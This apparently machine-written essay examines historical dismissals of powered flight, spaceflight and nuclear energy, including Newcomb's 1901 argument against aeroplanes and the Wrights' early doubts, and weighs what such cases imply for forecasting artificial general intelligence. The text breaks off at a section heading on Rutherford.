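# Past technologies that were dismissed in advance, and what they teach about forecasting AGI

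## The argument from past dismissals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Experts disagree about when it will come and how much it will change. The argument from past dismissals is that expert doubts about AGI deserve little weight, because eminent scientists dismissed flight, atomic energy, spaceflight and computers, sometimes only a few years before each arrived. Enthusiasts for space travel were using a version of this argument in the 1930s, and the people who now apply it to AI mostly rely on the same few stories.

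### Terms

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) deliberately define AGI loosely, as AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks. Under this definition, two people can agree about what every existing machine can do and still give different dates for AGI, because one takes "a range of tasks" to mean many tasks and the other takes it to mean nearly all.

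A singularity is a proposed point at which technological change, driven by machines that improve machines, becomes too fast to foresee or follow. Fisher and Severini trace this use of the word to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which appeared in print in 1958. The idea goes back at least to 1909, when the historian Henry Adams extended the doubling pattern of coal extraction to human thought and concluded that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, revived the idea in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later put the date in the mid-2040s. Someone can expect AGI without expecting a singularity, because they may doubt that the machines will improve themselves at a runaway pace.

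A transformative technology changes how most people live or how fast the economy grows. Farming and industry are the standard examples, and the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) compares AI with them. The aeroplane is a doubtful case by that standard, although people who argue from past dismissals often cite it.

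### Four kinds of dismissal

A dismissal is a claim, made in advance, that a technology is impossible, far off, useless or of little effect. Writers on both sides of the argument tend not to distinguish between these four claims.

- Impossible: in 1926 Professor A. W. Bickerton calculated that no explosive held enough energy to escape the Earth, and called a shot at the moon "basically impossible".
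- Not soon: in December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the American scientific war effort, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years".
- No use: after the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb granted that flying machines might exist but thought they could never carry a passenger as well as a pilot.
- Small effect: in 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it now stands at about 92%.

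The stories of Bickerton, Bush and Newcomb come from Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which *Quotes* (2025) excerpts at length. The figures on internet use come from Fisher and Severini, who add that Modis offered the 72% as a rough notion, not a scientific forecast.

We can learn little about one kind of mistaken dismissal from another. Bickerton got the physics wrong, and a careful reader could have found the error on paper, since the fuel does not itself have to leave the Earth. Bush was guessing about engineering and budgets, and he was right that nobody in 1945 knew how to build such a rocket. The Soviet Union built one and used it to launch the first satellite in 1957. People can disagree about whether twelve years counts as "many", and "not soon" dismissals are often hard to judge in this way because few of them include a date. Someone who thinks today that AGI is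 fifty years off is making Bush's kind of claim, so Bickerton's error has no bearing on it.

Doubts about AI divide along the same lines. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes a report in which the AI100 group of researchers said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. He separately answers the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought such machines were too distant to worry about and compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start preparing. The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts the size of AI's effect. Fisher and Severini report that he refused to forecast more than ten years ahead and expected far less from AI within that span than its enthusiasts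 do.

### Clarke's two failures

Clarke, a science fiction writer who had described the communications satellite in 1945, sorted wrong predictions into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept where they lead. Clarke put most opponents of flight and spaceflight in this class. He pointed out that the equations of space travel had been in print for years, and he thought the critics lacked courage more than intellect. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

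Clarke's example of failed imagination is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could measure the distances and motions of heavenly bodies but would never learn their chemistry. That was a reasonable view when chemists needed a sample to work on. The spectroscope later let astronomers determine a star's composition from its light, and within half a century of Comte's death almost all of astronomy was astrophysics. Clarke also counts the physicist Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as a failure of imagination, because Rutherford died before anyone had discovered fission.

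Clarke's distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination matters for forecasting AGI. If AGI's doubters suffer from a failure of nerve, the ideas needed to build it already exist, and someone should be able to identify them. If they suffer from a failure of imagination, building AGI still requires a discovery that nobody has made. Clarke held that such breakthroughs "can never be anticipated", so although the doubters would be wrong, the believers would have no better basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

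Clarke summed up his lesson in what is now called his first law. When a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, he is almost certainly right, but when he says it is impossible, he is "very probably wrong". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) applies the law, half in jest, to Russell, who says that superintelligent AI is possible and who at 58 was distinguished but a little young to count as elderly. In 1977 Isaac Asimov added the corollary that if the lay public fervently supports an idea that the elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

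Clarke's law applies only to claims that something is impossible. Clarke wrote that his book dealt with "what, not with when", and that ten years and ten thousand were all the same for his purposes. Anyone who quotes the law against a researcher who expects AGI in 2080 is misapplying it. Clarke was also more open about failed hopes than many who cite him. He listed inventions and discoveries that nobody had foreseen, such as X-rays and nuclear energy, alongside things people had imagined for centuries. The second list includes flying machines, spaceships, artificial life, immortality, levitation and telepathy, and Clarke said that some of its entries might be impossible. In the earlier text of the chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints, he concedes that accurate long-range prediction is probably more an act of faith than of logic.

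### Yudkowsky's version

The most influential application of this argument to AI is the 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky argues that people fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm makes it acceptable to leave because everyone then knows that everyone else knows about the fire. Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, restates his thesis as the claim that no development short of AGI will make the problem so plain that alarm stops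 being embarrassing. She doubts that the main function of a fire alarm is to create shared knowledge and, as *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* summarises her reply, points out that people often ignore real ones.

Yudkowsky's historical argument, which does not depend on who is right about alarms, begins with the claim that big developments look decades away until just before they arrive, even to the people who make them. He cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that flight was fifty years off, and the physicist Enrico Fermi, who doubted the nuclear chain reaction three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the solution is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is almost no help in predicting the date. He does not claim that "fifty years" always turns out to mean two.

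A forecaster can say that a technology is fifty years away shortly before it arrives without having made a mistake. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls, however many have already failed. Suppose a breakthrough works the same way, with a 2% chance of arriving each year. A forecaster with perfect judgement will say "fifty years" right up until it arrives. The chance of arrival within two years is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, so roughly one in twenty-five technologies that deserve a "fifty years" will arrive within two. We should therefore expect a few spectacular misses even from good forecasters. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it means that even a sound expert estimate gives no warning, but it weakens the cruder claim that past misses prove past experts incompetent.

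Yudkowsky also argues that progress depends on the best-informed people in a field, not the average ones. By the time Fermi was three months from a working reactor, he no longer thought one was remote, because he could see how to build it. A physicist outside the project could still have thought a reactor was decades away when Fermi's was already running. Most experts who give an opinion about AGI are outsiders in this sense, and few correct for it.

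Yudkowsky says experts judge the difficulty of a goal by the tools they have today. In articles by heads of AI laboratories, he finds three recurring reasons for thinking AGI is distant, all of them about the present: the writer does not know how to build it, current results take painful effort, and current systems are still stupid in ways the writer sees every day. He asked on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field can do now with neural networks, and the most common answer was five. People at the frontier will always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do the easy parts, so it will still feel hard as AGI approaches.

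Finally, hindsight makes the signs of a breakthrough seem plain, because histories of flight or the atomic bomb present a neat line of advances. Yudkowsky advises reading the newspapers of the time, in which enthusiasts proclaimed a revolution and sober scientists doubted it, much as both had done decades earlier. He concludes that nobody should put off work on AGI safety until a clear sign appears. He doesn't predict a date for AGI, and neither does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the later book he wrote with Nate Soares. In the book's online supplement, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones. The physicist Leo Szilard could warn in 1939 that atomic weapons were possible, but he could not have written that the first would be ready in six years.

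### What history can test

Historians can check several of these claims about the past. They can use letters and lectures to find out what inventors expected and when, though the record needs care. *Overconfident Pessimism* quotes Wright's "fifty years" from a speech he gave in 1908, but the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement changes the figure to a thousand. Historians can also check whether outsiders lagged behind insiders by comparing what the press and other scientists wrote with a project's own papers, though wartime secrecy makes the atomic bomb an unusual case. The claim about tools is only partly testable. Historians can read the reasons experts gave, and Bickerton's reliance on nitroglycerine fits the pattern, but they can't check what the experts left unsaid. A figure gathered on Twitter is weak evidence at best.

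History can make the prediction that no agreed sign will precede AGI more or less plausible, but it can't settle it. Events since 2017 mostly favour the prediction. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI systems have passed tests that people had proposed as signs, without any general agreement that AGI was close, although some people thought the release of ChatGPT came near to being an alarm. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that began with a researcher's resignation post, when millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. Yudkowsky had guessed that a Hollywood film would set off any such panic, so he was wrong about the trigger. But the panic doesn't refute the prediction, because people can fear a catastrophe without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

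### Two replies

Critics answer that the cases are hand-picked. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that they and Russell draw on nearly the same few stories. People looking for embarrassing forecasts will find four about as easily whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time, so finding four is almost no evidence of how often experts are right. Doubters also choose their history selectively. The roboticist Rodney Brooks admits in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy to fit them.

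How much this reply weakens the argument depends on what the argument is meant to prove. Ord's conclusion in *The Precipice* is modest: when eminent scientists denounce a technology, that is a reason for scepticism, but "not to bet our lives against it". A few real failures are enough to support that. Russell (2014) is similarly careful in *Of myths and moonshine*, where he points out that Szilard conceived the chain reaction within a day of Rutherford's dismissal, but says that this proves nothing about AI. Hand-picking can also mislead only so far when the pool is small. If the aeroplane and the atomic bomb belong among the hundred most important technologies, and each took nearly everyone by surprise, then at least 2% of important technologies did so. That minimum is low, but not negligible when the stakes are high. The stronger conclusion, that expert doubts deserve little weight, needs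 an actual rate of error, which a list of anecdotes can't provide.

The other reply is that AGI is unlike the earlier cases. Fisher and Severini argue that anyone who expects it soon must assume that intelligence can exist outside biology and that people would recognise it, that history follows much the same pattern over very long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The Wright brothers needed no theory of history, and people agreed on what would count as flying. In 1935 P. E. Cleator, founder of the British Interplanetary Society, asked readers of his book on rockets to remember how impossible flight had once seemed. The astronomer Richard van der Riet Woolley made a similar reply in his review for *Nature*, calling the analogy misleading and the whole scheme "essentially impracticable". Woolley was wrong about rockets, but his case is also hand-picked, since nobody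 would have reprinted a review that rightly rejected the same appeal from the inventor of a perpetual motion machine.

### Hindsight bias and the kinds of evidence

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important. A reader who knows that the Wright brothers succeeded notices the glider experiments and skips over the failures, which looked just as significant at the time.

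Yudkowsky uses hindsight bias to explain why people expect a clear warning, which he argues will never come. Clarke is vulnerable to the same bias, because he was writing after the event when he said that the facts pointed to an "inescapable conclusion" and that the critics lacked the courage to accept it. Both can be right, since Clarke is discussing whether a technology is possible and Yudkowsky is discussing when it will arrive. But people who draw on both should notice the tension between Clarke's suggestion that critics with enough courage could have foreseen the future and Yudkowsky's view that the signs were always open to dispute.

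Case histories are the best protection against this, provided the historian works from what people wrote at the time. They can show what a doubter knew, what kind of dismissal he made and whether his reasons were bad or he was only unlucky, but not how often experts err. *Failures in technology forecasting?* quotes the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's complaint that most writing on long-range forecasting is anecdotal, with one side citing a few prescient predictions and the other a few failures.

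Calculating a rate requires a collection of forecasts that someone assembled without regard to the outcome and then marked right or wrong. Armstrong and Sotala assessed past predictions about AI and found them "as confident as they are diverse", ranging from claims that AI is impossible to claims that it is just around the corner. Many old forecasts are also hard to score because they have no date or no clear test of success, so the scorer has to decide what the forecaster meant.

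Statistical models rely on measurements rather than opinion. They extend a measured series, such as the size of the world economy or a count of how often some kind of event has happened, to produce a probability or a date. The result does not depend on anyone's nerve or imagination, but it does depend on the choice of curve. Kurzweil and Modis have argued for years over whether technological progress is exponential or the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The two curves look much alike for a long stretch. Adams's line to infinity and Modis's 72% both came from extending a trend, and they missed in opposite directions.

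## Powered flight

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb published the most detailed case against the aeroplane in 1901, while the Wright brothers were still testing gliders. He gave his reasons in full, so readers can tell which were already wrong at the time and which became outdated later.

### Newcomb's argument in 1901

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article in the September 1901 issue of McClure's Magazine, Newcomb did not answer the question in his title with a yes or no. He expected readers to remind him that philosophers had called things impossible that later happened, so he asked what a flying machine would need. If physicists learned to control gravity, ships might fly above the air, but nobody knew what caused gravity. Otherwise the air had to hold the machine up, either by floating it like a balloon or by pressing on its wings. Newcomb thought a steerable balloon might be possible,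 but that it would never carry ordinary traffic because it would need a thousand times the bulk of a train with the same load and would meet a hundred times the resistance.

Newcomb used geometry to argue against winged machines. Suppose an engineer builds two machines to the same design, one twice as long as the other in every dimension. The larger has eight times the volume and weight but only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. Newcomb estimated that a bigger engine would give more than four times the horsepower but less than eight, too little to make up for the added weight. He concluded that the smallest possible flying machine would be the first to succeed. He saw the same law among animals, where flyers range in size from insects to the condor, which reportedly struggles to take off after a heavy meal.

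Making the wings thinner would save weight but weaken them. Newcomb said the problem could be solved with a metal strong enough to make a powerful engine light, if a sheet of it twenty metres square and a millimetre thick were as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Such a sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so the metal could be at most about 2.5 times as dense as water. Aluminium, at 2.7 times, is almost light enough, but no metal is stiff enough, because a sheet that thin sags under its own weight. Without the new material, Newcomb wrote, the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and would carry "nothing heavier than an insect".

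He also had practical objections. He argued that a steamship with a broken engine floats until help comes, but a flying machine would fall. Flying from Boston to New York would hardly be faster or cheaper than taking the train, and loading and unloading account for much of the cost of freight. Even with a new metal or a new force, he expected a flying machine to carry only its owner. Clarke attributes a similar remark about passengers to him, made after the Wrights had flown.

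Newcomb said his main point was that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is an unsound inference when the wonder in question is one that people have long sought and never found. Someone in 1801 trying to imagine the coming century, he argued, would have predicted a flying machine but not the steamship, the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to square the circle before they proved it impossible. Newcomb was replying directly to the argument from past dismissals, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, which is now the example people cite most readily to support that argument.

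### The autumn of 1903

In 1896 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, flew steam-driven models weighing about 25 to 30 pounds more than half a mile over the Potomac, so Newcomb's forecast about watchmakers and insects was already out of date when he wrote it. Langley then built a full-sized machine with government money. On 7 October 1903 his assistant Charles Manly tried to fly it, but it left its launching track and fell into the river.

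Two days later, the New York Times published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* (1903), which readers now remember for a single sentence. The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with none ten thousand. Mathematicians and mechanics might therefore produce a real flying machine in "from one million to ten million years", provided they could meanwhile improve the ratio of strength to weight in their materials. The writer gave no reason for multiplying the bird's time by a thousand. The whole piece is comic, and even jokes that Manly's cork jacket would keep him warm at high altitude, so the figure should not be scored as a considered forecast. Its one serious argument is that workshops never build a machine exactly to the calculations, and that flight would leave no room for the difference.

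Newcomb's second article appeared in the Independent on 22 October. He reprinted it in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906) and explains in the preface that he mixed in passages from the McClure's piece. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of the October version, repeats the cube argument, so that version contained it too.

Newcomb made some new arguments in October. He wrote that a bird is a complete machine with its own brain, whereas an aeroplane must carry a 150-pound man to supply one, so "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly". He thought flight needed a great discovery rather than a great invention, just as Marconi's wireless had needed the physics of Maxwell and Hertz. He also asked how an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second could ever stop, since only its speed holds it up and it would fall if it slowed down. Futility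 Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage, in which he doubted that any inventor had solved this problem even on paper.

He had also become more certain of his conclusion. He argued that no combination of known substances, machinery and forms of force could make "a practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances", and he considered this as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be. He allowed that such a machine might become possible with either a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and some new form of force to exploit it, or a way to reverse gravity.

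Langley tried again on 8 December. His machine darted upward, turned over in a circle and plunged into the river, according to *Accidents to the Lebaudy and Langley Flying Machines*, a report from the time. On 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, a Times editorial advised him to stop wasting his time and money (quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky*, 2011).

Langley's two crashes mainly tested one launching gear and one airframe, but they misled observers by looking like a test of whether flight was possible. The Smithsonian's memoir of his work reports that a French aviator flew a machine of essentially the same design nearly 500 feet in August 1907. The Smithsonian had a reason to defend the reputation of Langley, its late secretary, but even on a generous reading, the crashes gave Newcomb little evidence about machines of other designs.

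### Where the scaling argument fails

Engineers write the lift on a wing as

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed of the machine through it, S is the wing area, and C is a coefficient that depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. Newcomb's comparison of two machines holds v fixed. If the length doubles, weight rises eightfold and S fourfold, so v² has to double, and v has to rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. A machine k times as long needs √k times the speed. A toy glider that stays up at a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second would, if someone enlarged it a hundredfold, need 14 metres per second, or 31 miles an hour.

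Newcomb knew that lift depends on speed. In the October article he wrote that an engineer can calculate the speed at which a plane at any given angle will bear "any required weight". Yet a few pages later he stated the cube law without taking speed into account. He also knew of Hiram Maxim's experiment, in which a huge aeroplane, weighing 8,000 pounds according to Wilbur Wright, rose by itself while sliding along rails. Newcomb took Maxim's failure to continue as a sign that the difficulties were insurmountable.

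A larger machine does need more engine power relative to its weight. If the length is multiplied by k and the shape stays the same, drag remains the same fraction of weight, so the power needed, which is drag times speed, grows as k³ × √k. Doubling the length therefore takes about 11.3 times the power, while Newcomb's enlarged engine gives at most eight times. The Wrights met this problem as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that each one flew worse. In *The Early History of the Airplane*, they put the increase in power at eight times for each doubling of length.

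Newcomb was right that enlargement makes flight harder, but a scaling law does not show at what size flight becomes impossible. He asked how many times an inventor could double a watch-sized machine before it fell as an inert mass, but he never worked out the answer. He would have needed figures for real engines, which were changing quickly. Octave Chanute, a railway and bridge engineer who had become the leading authority on flying machines, gave those figures to a Chicago audience in the same month as the McClure's article. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901, steam engines had come down to 10 pounds per horsepower and petrol engines to between 12½ and 15. A 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds at the old figure, nearly as much as the entire 1903 Flyer with its pilot, but only 150 to 180 pounds at the 1901 figures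 for petrol engines.

Alexander Graham Bell found another way round the law by combining many small surfaces instead of enlarging one model. Newcomb conceded the point, then asked how anyone would combine the forces of ten thousand clockwork flyers. Chanute had already given part of the answer in 1896, when he stacked one wing above another and braced them with struts and diagonal wires, like a bridge truss. A thin sheet bends easily because it has almost no depth. The Wrights' version set two cloth-covered frames about six feet apart, and the wires turned most of the bending into simple tension and compression. This made the structure stiff enough using spruce, muslin and steel wire, with no new metal.

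### The lift of the 1903 Flyer

The figures for the longest flight of 17 December 1903 survive in a letter by Ferdinand Ferber, a French officer and experimenter who got them from Chanute within weeks. An editor's note to *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright* reproduces Ferber's letter. Ferber lists a wing area of 47.3 square metres, a weight of 338.61 kilograms and a flight of 266 metres in 59 seconds against a wind of 10 metres per second. The weight agrees with the Wrights' account, in which they designed for 600 pounds with the pilot and then added 150, a total of about 340 kilograms.

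- Airspeed: 266 ÷ 59 + 10 ≈ 14.5 metres per second.
- Weight: 338.61 × 9.81 ≈ 3,320 newtons.
- Lift for C = 1, in air of ordinary density: ½ × 1.225 × 14.5² × 47.3 ≈ 6,090 newtons.
- Coefficient needed: 3,320 ÷ 6,090 ≈ 0.55.

The Wrights themselves reported flying 852 feet into a 20-mile-per-hour wind, which lowers the calculated airspeed to 13.3 metres per second and raises the lift coefficient to 0.64. A thin curved wing can reach a coefficient of about 1 before it stalls, so on either set of figures the Flyer could produce more lift than it needed.

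The Wrights' machine had little power to spare. Its motor gave 12 horsepower, and the Wrights calculated that their propellers turned 66% of that into useful work, or about 5,900 watts. At 14 metres per second, that can overcome about 420 newtons of drag, an eighth of the machine's weight. The Wrights thought the propellers Maxim and Langley had used wasted much more power, and with those the same engine might not have been enough to fly.

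Newcomb worried about landing because he imagined a very small wing. He pictured a plane ten feet square, which has 100 square feet of surface and must go very fast to carry a man. The Flyer had about 510 square feet and flew through the air at less than 50 feet per second. Flying into the wind, it moved over the sand at about 15 feet per second, the speed of a runner.

### Other dismissals and how far to trust them

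Joseph Le Conte, a geologist at the University of California, had made a similar argument in Popular Science Monthly in 1888. He reasoned that flying animals can weigh no more than about fifty pounds, and that no machine would be as effective as an animal. Since a machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds, he concluded that a self-propelled flying machine was "physically impossible", but the Wright Flyer flew at fifteen times his fifty-pound limit.

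In the North American Review in December 1901, George Melville, the chief engineer of the US Navy, described confident prophecies of success in flight as "wholly unwarranted, if not absurd". Popular accounts apply the phrase to flying machines themselves, which makes his claim sound stronger than it was. Wilbur Wright might have agreed with the milder claim in the summer of 1901.

Lord Kelvin's dismissal of flight is genuine but slight. In 1896 Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who was reviving the British Aeronautical Society, wrote to him about the society. Kelvin replied that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" (as quoted by Quotewise), but gave no calculation. Collections of bad predictions also have him saying in 1895 that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but that attribution is doubtful. In an internet forum thread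 titled *The Wright Flyer*, Mr. Miskatonic went through Kelvin's supposed remarks on flight and found a stated source only for the letter.

People often quote Newcomb as saying that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but the quotation looks invented. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Simon Newcomb* notes that it always appears without a source. Newcomb wrote enough similar things that there is no need to use it.

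### What the builders knew

The people who expected success had made measurements or built gliders. By 1810, Sir George Cayley, an English landowner, had proposed using a fixed surface for lift and an engine for thrust, so nobody had to copy a flapping wing. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift of curved wings and then made some two thousand glides on them, a few longer than 1,000 feet, before a crash killed him in 1896. His glides showed that wings of wood and cloth could carry a man, and that a flyer without an engine glides rather than falling like Newcomb's wounded bird. Newcomb's 1901 article and the 1906 reprint never mention Lilienthal.

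Chanute read the history of failures differently from Newcomb. He collected every attempt he could find, and in the *Conclusion* to his *Progress in Flying Machines* he asked how the failures could contribute to eventual success. One answer was that experimenters had neglected balance. In August 1893, in the chapter *Aeroplanes*, he wrote that Lilienthal was attacking the most difficult remaining problem, keeping a machine in equilibrium.

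On 18 September 1901, with Newcomb's article still on sale, Chanute introduced Wilbur Wright to the Western Society of Engineers. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wright (1901) divided the difficulties into wings, power, and balance and steering. He said that engineers had to a certain extent solved the first two, and that the age of flying machines would arrive once someone solved the third. Newcomb thought the obstacle was metal and did not discuss steering. The brothers had also dealt with the problem of landing three years before Newcomb raised it. In 1900 they had landed gliders at over 20 miles an hour while lying flat, without hurting themselves.

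Newcomb was an eminent astronomer. By Clarke's definition his error was a failure of nerve, because the information that would have corrected him was already in print, but it looks more like he had not read the engineers' work. His case is good evidence that a famous scientist can lag far behind the specialists in a neighbouring field. It is weaker evidence that specialists underrate their own prospects, for which people usually cite Wilbur Wright.

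### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The Wright brothers left Kitty Hawk discouraged in August 1901. Their new glider, the largest anyone had flown, produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes turned opposite to the way they intended. Wilbur made a gloomy forecast, which survives in three versions.

The fifty years that Yudkowsky cites come from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. In another recollection, quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, he predicted that men would fly some day but not "within our lifetime". The third version, a thousand years, comes from Orville's later memory. All three are recollections, and by 1908 Wilbur was a celebrity telling a modest joke against himself. He was 34 in 1901, so the first two versions are roughly the same forecast. He probably thought success was decades away,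 but he was not calling flight impossible. His first letter to Chanute, in May 1900, begins by confessing his belief that men could fly.

The forecast lasted a few months at most, because the Wright brothers discovered that the published tables of air pressure, on which every designer relied, were unreliable. Recognised authorities differed by 50% on even the simplest measurement. The brothers built two testing machines and measured nearly fifty small wing surfaces at angles from 0 to 45 degrees. In the autumn of 1902 they made close to a thousand glides with a new machine, some longer than 600 feet, and by then they had learned to coordinate a movable rudder with the twisting of the wings. O'Malley's *It was encouraging to learn ...* quotes the biographer Fred Kelly on Orville's eventual view that the bad tables meant they needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible.

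This supports Yudkowsky's claim that the feeling of not knowing how to proceed is a poor guide to when a technology will arrive. It also shows how quickly an insider's estimate can change once he finds the error holding him up, since Wilbur would have given a very different number in late 1902.

### What Newcomb got right

Newcomb's warning about past wonders is logically sound. The success of the telegraph was no evidence that men would fly, nor is the success of the aeroplane, taken alone, evidence for any later machine. But his own rule is no better as a test, because every invention that people have long wanted is "long sought and never found" until someone finds it. That description fits the aeroplane of 1901 as well as it fits the perpetual motion machine. Wilbur Wright relied on more specific evidence. In a 1909 deposition that Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears* reprints,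 he said that people had treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility", and that he and Orville had taken hope from the great variety of bodies with which animals fly. Birds and insects showed that flight was possible, but only at their own weights.

Several of Newcomb's technical guesses were good. He noticed that the cube law favours airships, because their lift grows in proportion to their volume, and he proposed one at least 200 feet across and 800 to 1,000 feet long. The *Hindenburg*, which carried paying passengers over the Atlantic in 1936, was narrower but just over 800 feet long. He also wondered why so few inventors had tried two sets of sails rotating in opposite directions, an arrangement some helicopters now use. His doubts about the usefulness of flying machines were right for some years. In a passage reprinted by Smithsonian Education, the Wrights expected powered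 aircraft always to be somewhat expensive and looked forward to flying as a sport.

### How slowly the news spread

Ferber, who had a strong interest in the Wright brothers' flights, wrote in January 1904 that they were "not as wonderful as they say" and that the winter break gave the French six months' respite. That spring, about a dozen reporters came to a pasture outside Dayton, Ohio, where the brothers had moved their trials. The engine misfired and the machine travelled about sixty feet. After one more unsuccessful visit, none of the reporters returned.

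The Wright brothers kept flying beside a public road and an electric railway. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur flew 24 miles in 38 minutes in a machine made of wood, cloth and wire with a petrol engine, which met even Newcomb's condition that flight cover long distances. Kelly later asked the Dayton newspapermen why they had printed so little, and recorded their answers in *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*. Dan Kumler, a former city editor, said that railway passengers used to come to his office to ask the same thing, and that "we just didn't believe it". Luther Beard of the Dayton Journal often rode home in the same railway car as the brothers and felt sorry for them. According to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*, the first complete account of their work appeared in a beekeeping journal.

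Kelly blames scientists such as Newcomb, whose articles were read by many editors but few members of the public. That is plausible, though he was interviewing embarrassed men decades later. The Wrights thought the reporters knew that airships had already made longer trips and did not see how an aeroplane differed. Whichever mattered more, a working aeroplane did not convince people who lived eight miles away, which is a stronger form of the delay that Yudkowsky expects before AGI.

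Newcomb left his "demonstration" unchanged when he reprinted the essay in 1906, at least eight months after the 24-mile flight. In 1911, two years after Newcomb died, Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in stages. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opened by quoting Newcomb's argument that such a flight was impossible.

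## Nuclear energy and the atomic bomb

Unlike the Wright brothers' airplane, which required better measurements, the atomic bomb required the discovery of a new natural phenomenon. That enabling discovery was nuclear fission, in which the nucleus of a heavy atom splits into two large pieces. Two German chemists discovered it in December 1938. A physicist who doubted atomic energy in 1933 was therefore doubting something different from one who doubted the bomb in 1940, though retellings sometimes conflate the two.

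### Early believers

Scientists knew that atoms held enormous amounts of energy decades before anyone could release it. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings. That year Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with the physicist Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only "a suitable detonator". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) follows the debate through the next four decades and reports that Soddy also identified the obstacle, in lectures he gave around 1904. A chemical explosive goes off because each part ignites the next, but a radioactive atom that breaks up does not set off its neighbours.

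In H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, people learn to control the rate of radioactive decay and make atomic bombs, which destroy the world's great cities in a war set in 1956. Rutherford answered Wells in a lecture that April, saying that every attempt to alter the rate of decay had failed and that the idea "does not at present seem at all promising". Real atomic bombs were used in 1945, only eleven years before the date Wells chose. Rutherford was right about decay, though, because those bombs did not work by speeding it up.

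Opinion stayed divided through the 1920s. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that atomic energy was inevitable, though it might take a century. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane also expected it, but not until after people had travelled to the moon. The physicist Robert Millikan doubted it, and thought that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". Measurements of atomic weights supported him, because they showed that only the heaviest elements would release energy by breaking up, and these make up less than 1% of matter. He overlooked that even 1% of the earth's crust is a very large amount of material.

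Optimists about nuclear energy had an existence proof in the stars, which already did what the machines were meant to do. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that stars stay hot by fusing hydrogen into helium. This showed that matter could release nuclear energy, but not how to release it on earth. Badash and colleagues find that the optimists all relied on improving processes physicists already knew, and that nobody predicted fission.

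### Rutherford's "moonshine"

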